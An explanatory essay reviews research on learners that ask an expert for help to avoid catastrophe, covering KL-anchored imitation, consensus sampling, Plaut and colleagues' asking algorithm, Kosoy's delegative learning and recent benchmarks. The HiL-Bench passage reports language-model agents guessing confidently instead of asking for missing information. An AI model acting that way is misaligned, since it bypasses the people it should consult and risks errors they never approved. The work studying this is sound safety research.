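In their work on language models, Cohen and colleagues showed that a KL limit can fail when the anchor is an ordinary predictor of trusted people. They propose using the imitator that asks as the anchor instead, and describe the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do." The formula for the KL divergence divides by the anchor's probabilities, so lowering any of them can only raise the total. Since the imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the expert's, any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the expert. If the expert never takes an action, the anchor gives it zero probability, and no policy within the limit can take it, however large the reward.

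The stricter anchor can also make it hard for the learner to act without exceeding its allowed divergence. At the strange junction, where the anchor's probabilities add up to only 0.2, even the closest policy that always acts diverges from the anchor by ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats. Six such junctions would use up nearly all of a 10-nat allowance. The learner must therefore be able to decline to choose, and ideally it would then ask the expert.

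When Cohen and colleagues proposed this anchor, nobody could test it because it couldn't be computed for a realistic task. The ideal list contains every computable policy. Restricting it to fast programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are still far too many to run. Leaving some out is risky, since a missing model might be the only one that gives a disastrous action a low probability. Cohen and colleagues think a group of neural networks might roughly substitute for the list, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

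*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a similar method that a computer can run. In its simplest form, the program picks one of several models at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that response, divided by the average probability across all the models. Otherwise it abstains. At the junction described earlier, the program draws A with probability 0.6 and accepts it with probability 0.5/0.6, so it outputs A 50 per cent of the time. It outputs B 30 per cent of the time and abstains 20 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the other imitator asks the expert.

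This method suits long texts because the program only needs the probabilities of the response it drew, not of every possible response. In the general version, the program may try up to R times and uses the average of the s lowest probabilities instead of the single lowest. The chance of a harmful response is then at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

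The method is useful only if safe models often give similar probabilities to the same responses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even safe language models may overlap very little, in which case the method will nearly always abstain. It also has no expert to learn from, so the models' disagreements don't shrink over time.

### Maximising the chance of no catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that tries to maximise the probability that it never causes a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. That probability is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A driver who avoids a fatal crash with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 junctions has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. The method does not use weights based on Bayes' rule, which are hard to compute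 in complex settings.

The agent's shortfall is the expert's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The agent learns only from the expert's answers. It never observes either probability, just as a driver who gets through a junction doesn't learn how close she came to crashing.

In general, such an agent must keep asking at a steady rate, or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the expert never would. To see why, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a single coin toss determines which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action's risk is zero at the edges of the section, peaks at 0.00005 in the middle and averages 0.000025.

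An agent that acts a million times and asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 risky actions. Each has only a 0.000025 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent keeps taking them because it never learns which actions are risky. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about e^(−450,000 × 0.000025), or one in 77,000.

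### How asking can become rare

The result changes if the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the class's *VC dimension*. For two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which each possible combination of actions matches some policy in the class. Rules of the form "brake if the junction is closer than a certain distance" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule brakes at the farther of two distances and not at the nearer. The class built from coin tosses has a VC dimension of 10,000. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension that doesn't grow with the length of the run, and situations that aren't too concentrated on a few points. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the theorem requires a stricter condition on the class.

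The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues builds on Hedge, the method behind the Diplomacy programs, and works as follows:

1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates the expert's class, and give them equal weights.
2. At each step, ask the expert with a small fixed probability. After his answer, lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. Select a policy, usually at random according to the weights, and note the action it recommends.
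4. Search the stored answers for the most similar situation in which the expert chose that action. If even that one is too different, ask the expert, do what he does and store his answer.
5. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the comparison with stored answers limits how bad each one can be. Suppose the agent makes 20 mistakes, and each raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points. Together they raise it by at most about 2 percentage points. The designer sets a stricter standard of similarity for longer runs, so the total shortfall goes to zero as the run gets longer. The share of steps on which the agent asks the expert also goes to zero.

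The second part relies on an assumption the researchers call *local generalization*. Suppose the expert gave advice in situation x′, and the imitator follows it in the current situation, x. Compared with doing what the expert would do in x, this changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.01 per metre and the expert advised braking 60 metres from a junction, braking at 61 metres lowers that chance by at most one percentage point compared with what the expert would do there.

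Whether this holds depends on how distance is measured. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to find out how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant answer, but it doesn't need to know L or how the measure works.

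### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 analysis compares the agent and the expert on the same sequence of situations. An agent that drove into a ditch could still score well from then on by behaving as the expert would in a ditch. The 2025 paper instead starts both from the same place, lets each go its own way, and compares their total rewards. Some mistakes then lead to states from which the agent cannot get back.

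An agent with a good enough guarantee against catastrophe will also earn nearly as much reward as the expert. Since the agent never sees how risky its actions are, its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies the similarity assumption. One can define catastrophe as ending up in some set of states that the expert would be less likely than the agent to enter. If the agent does well on all such definitions at once, its path through the states must stay close to the expert's.

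This agent may still need to ask an enormous number of questions. The table shows how often it asks according to the 2025 bound, ignoring constant factors. The dimension is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation.

| Dimension | Asks in a run of a million steps | Asks in a run of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% of steps | 0.6% of steps |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

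A camera image has many thousands of measurements, so an agent that compared raw images would have to ask the expert almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recordings from before the agent starts could significantly reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Why the earlier worst case still holds

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that questioning the expert during training doesn't help in the worst case, and Foster and colleagues prove a similar limit for a learner that chooses when to ask. Neither proof contradicts the results above, because both concern a learner that eventually has to act alone and can only guess in states it never saw in training.

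An imitator that can always ask the expert doesn't have to guess. Suppose a task has 1,000 states and 100 steps, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state at the same step. A learner that asks whenever it has no answer for the current state and step will never make a mistake. It will ask at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 questions, however many times it repeats the task. The expert has to spend time answering them, whereas a learner that guessed would lose reward when it guessed wrong.

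With infinitely many unrelated states, even this learner would never finish asking. The result about the 10,000 sections confirms that the learner needs more than permission to ask. It also needs some reason to think that an answer in one state applies in another.

### Learning to do better than the expert

The guarantees in the papers by Cohen and Plaut compare the learner with the expert, so a student driver will copy an instructor's habit of braking late. If all the plausible models of the instructor predict late braking, the student won't ask about it.

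*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how a learner that receives reward could do better. Kosoy calls a state a *trap* if entering it permanently lowers the reward the learner can earn. No learner can be sure of avoiding traps by trial and error. For example, if one of two buttons gives a point each time and the other ends all rewards forever, the learner can only find out which is which by pressing one.

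Kosoy's learner can *delegate* a decision to an advisor, who must never enter a trap and must take the best action at least occasionally. The learner randomly picks a hypothesis about the world and the advisor, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor would never take that action, and delegates if so.

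Suppose the instructor brakes late nine times in ten and early once, and neither leads to a trap. The learner finds out from him that braking early is safe, and from the reward that it is better, so it can brake early every time. If he never braked early, the learner would have no evidence that it was safe and would keep braking late.

If the learner values rewards over roughly the next 10,000 steps, Kosoy's bounds allow it to lose about a tenth of the best possible reward and to delegate about ten times, ignoring factors that don't depend on how far ahead it looks. But those factors grow rapidly with the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The 2025 agent can handle infinitely many states, but it isn't guaranteed to outperform its expert. Unlike the other two approaches, Kosoy's also needs a reward that measures the right thing.

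### Knowing when to ask in practice

Recent experiments suggest that recognising when to ask is difficult. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained programs to master grid puzzles, video games and robot tasks without help. They then tested the programs on unfamiliar versions of these tasks, with the option of handing control to a simulated expert the programs had never encountered. Each program's score was its reward minus a penalty for the expert's time, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

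The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than three. Asking the expert at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In 10 of the 19, simple measures of the program's confidence clearly outperformed a neural network trained to detect unfamiliar situations. The algorithm in Plaut's papers requires such a detector, and the theory assumes that it works perfectly.

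The researchers did find much better rules for when to ask, but only by training directly on the unfamiliar tasks with the expert present, which a real system couldn't do in advance. These rules usually worked better if they used the program's raw observations instead of only its internal activity. Apparently, training a program to act alone doesn't make its internal activity a convenient record of what it hasn't learned.

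*INSIGHT* (2025) tested ways of detecting when a robot needs help. In conditions similar to training, a detector trained with strong supervision caught 78 per cent of the moments when the robot needed help, and 80 per cent of its alarms were justified. A threshold on the robot model's uncertainty caught 82 per cent, but only 32 per cent of its alarms were justified. When the detector was trained with weak supervision, it caught 19 per cent.

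Agreement between models can be misleading too. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested how well the final agreement among language models separates right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. Final agreement scored 0.512, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that learned from similar text may share errors, and these models had also been through several rounds of consultation, which can remove disagreement without removing the error. A measure based on how the agreement formed did better, scoring 0.696. An imitator that asks the expert only when its models' final votes differ would miss many of these errors.

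Language-model agents also tend not to ask when they should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave leading agents tasks with some of the necessary information missing. With complete information, they succeeded 75 to 89 per cent of the time. When they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing, they succeeded only 4 to 24 per cent of the time, usually because they guessed confidently instead of asking. A smaller model, trained with rewards for asking the right questions without asking too many, improved at both asking and finishing tasks, including in subjects it hadn't trained on.

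### When the expert can't help

Asking the expert takes time. A doctor supervising a surgical robot may be able to take over in a difficult moment, but a driver has perhaps a second to respond to a skid. Frequent interruptions also tire the expert. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe an earlier experiment by Hoque and colleagues (2021) in which the imitator, once it started asking, kept asking until it was well past the difficulty. This interrupted the expert less often but required more questions in total.

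The expert's answer may be no better than the imitator's guess. An instructor who has never driven on ice will still answer if the car queries him about it, and the car will store that answer like any other. The guarantees ensure only that the car learns what the instructor would do, which may be wrong.

The car may still not ask in time when it meets black ice, because the camera doesn't show the ice. The road looks dry, so every plausible model predicts the same action from the instructor, and the stored answers include hundreds of similar roads. Plaut and colleagues' assumption that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation doesn't hold here.
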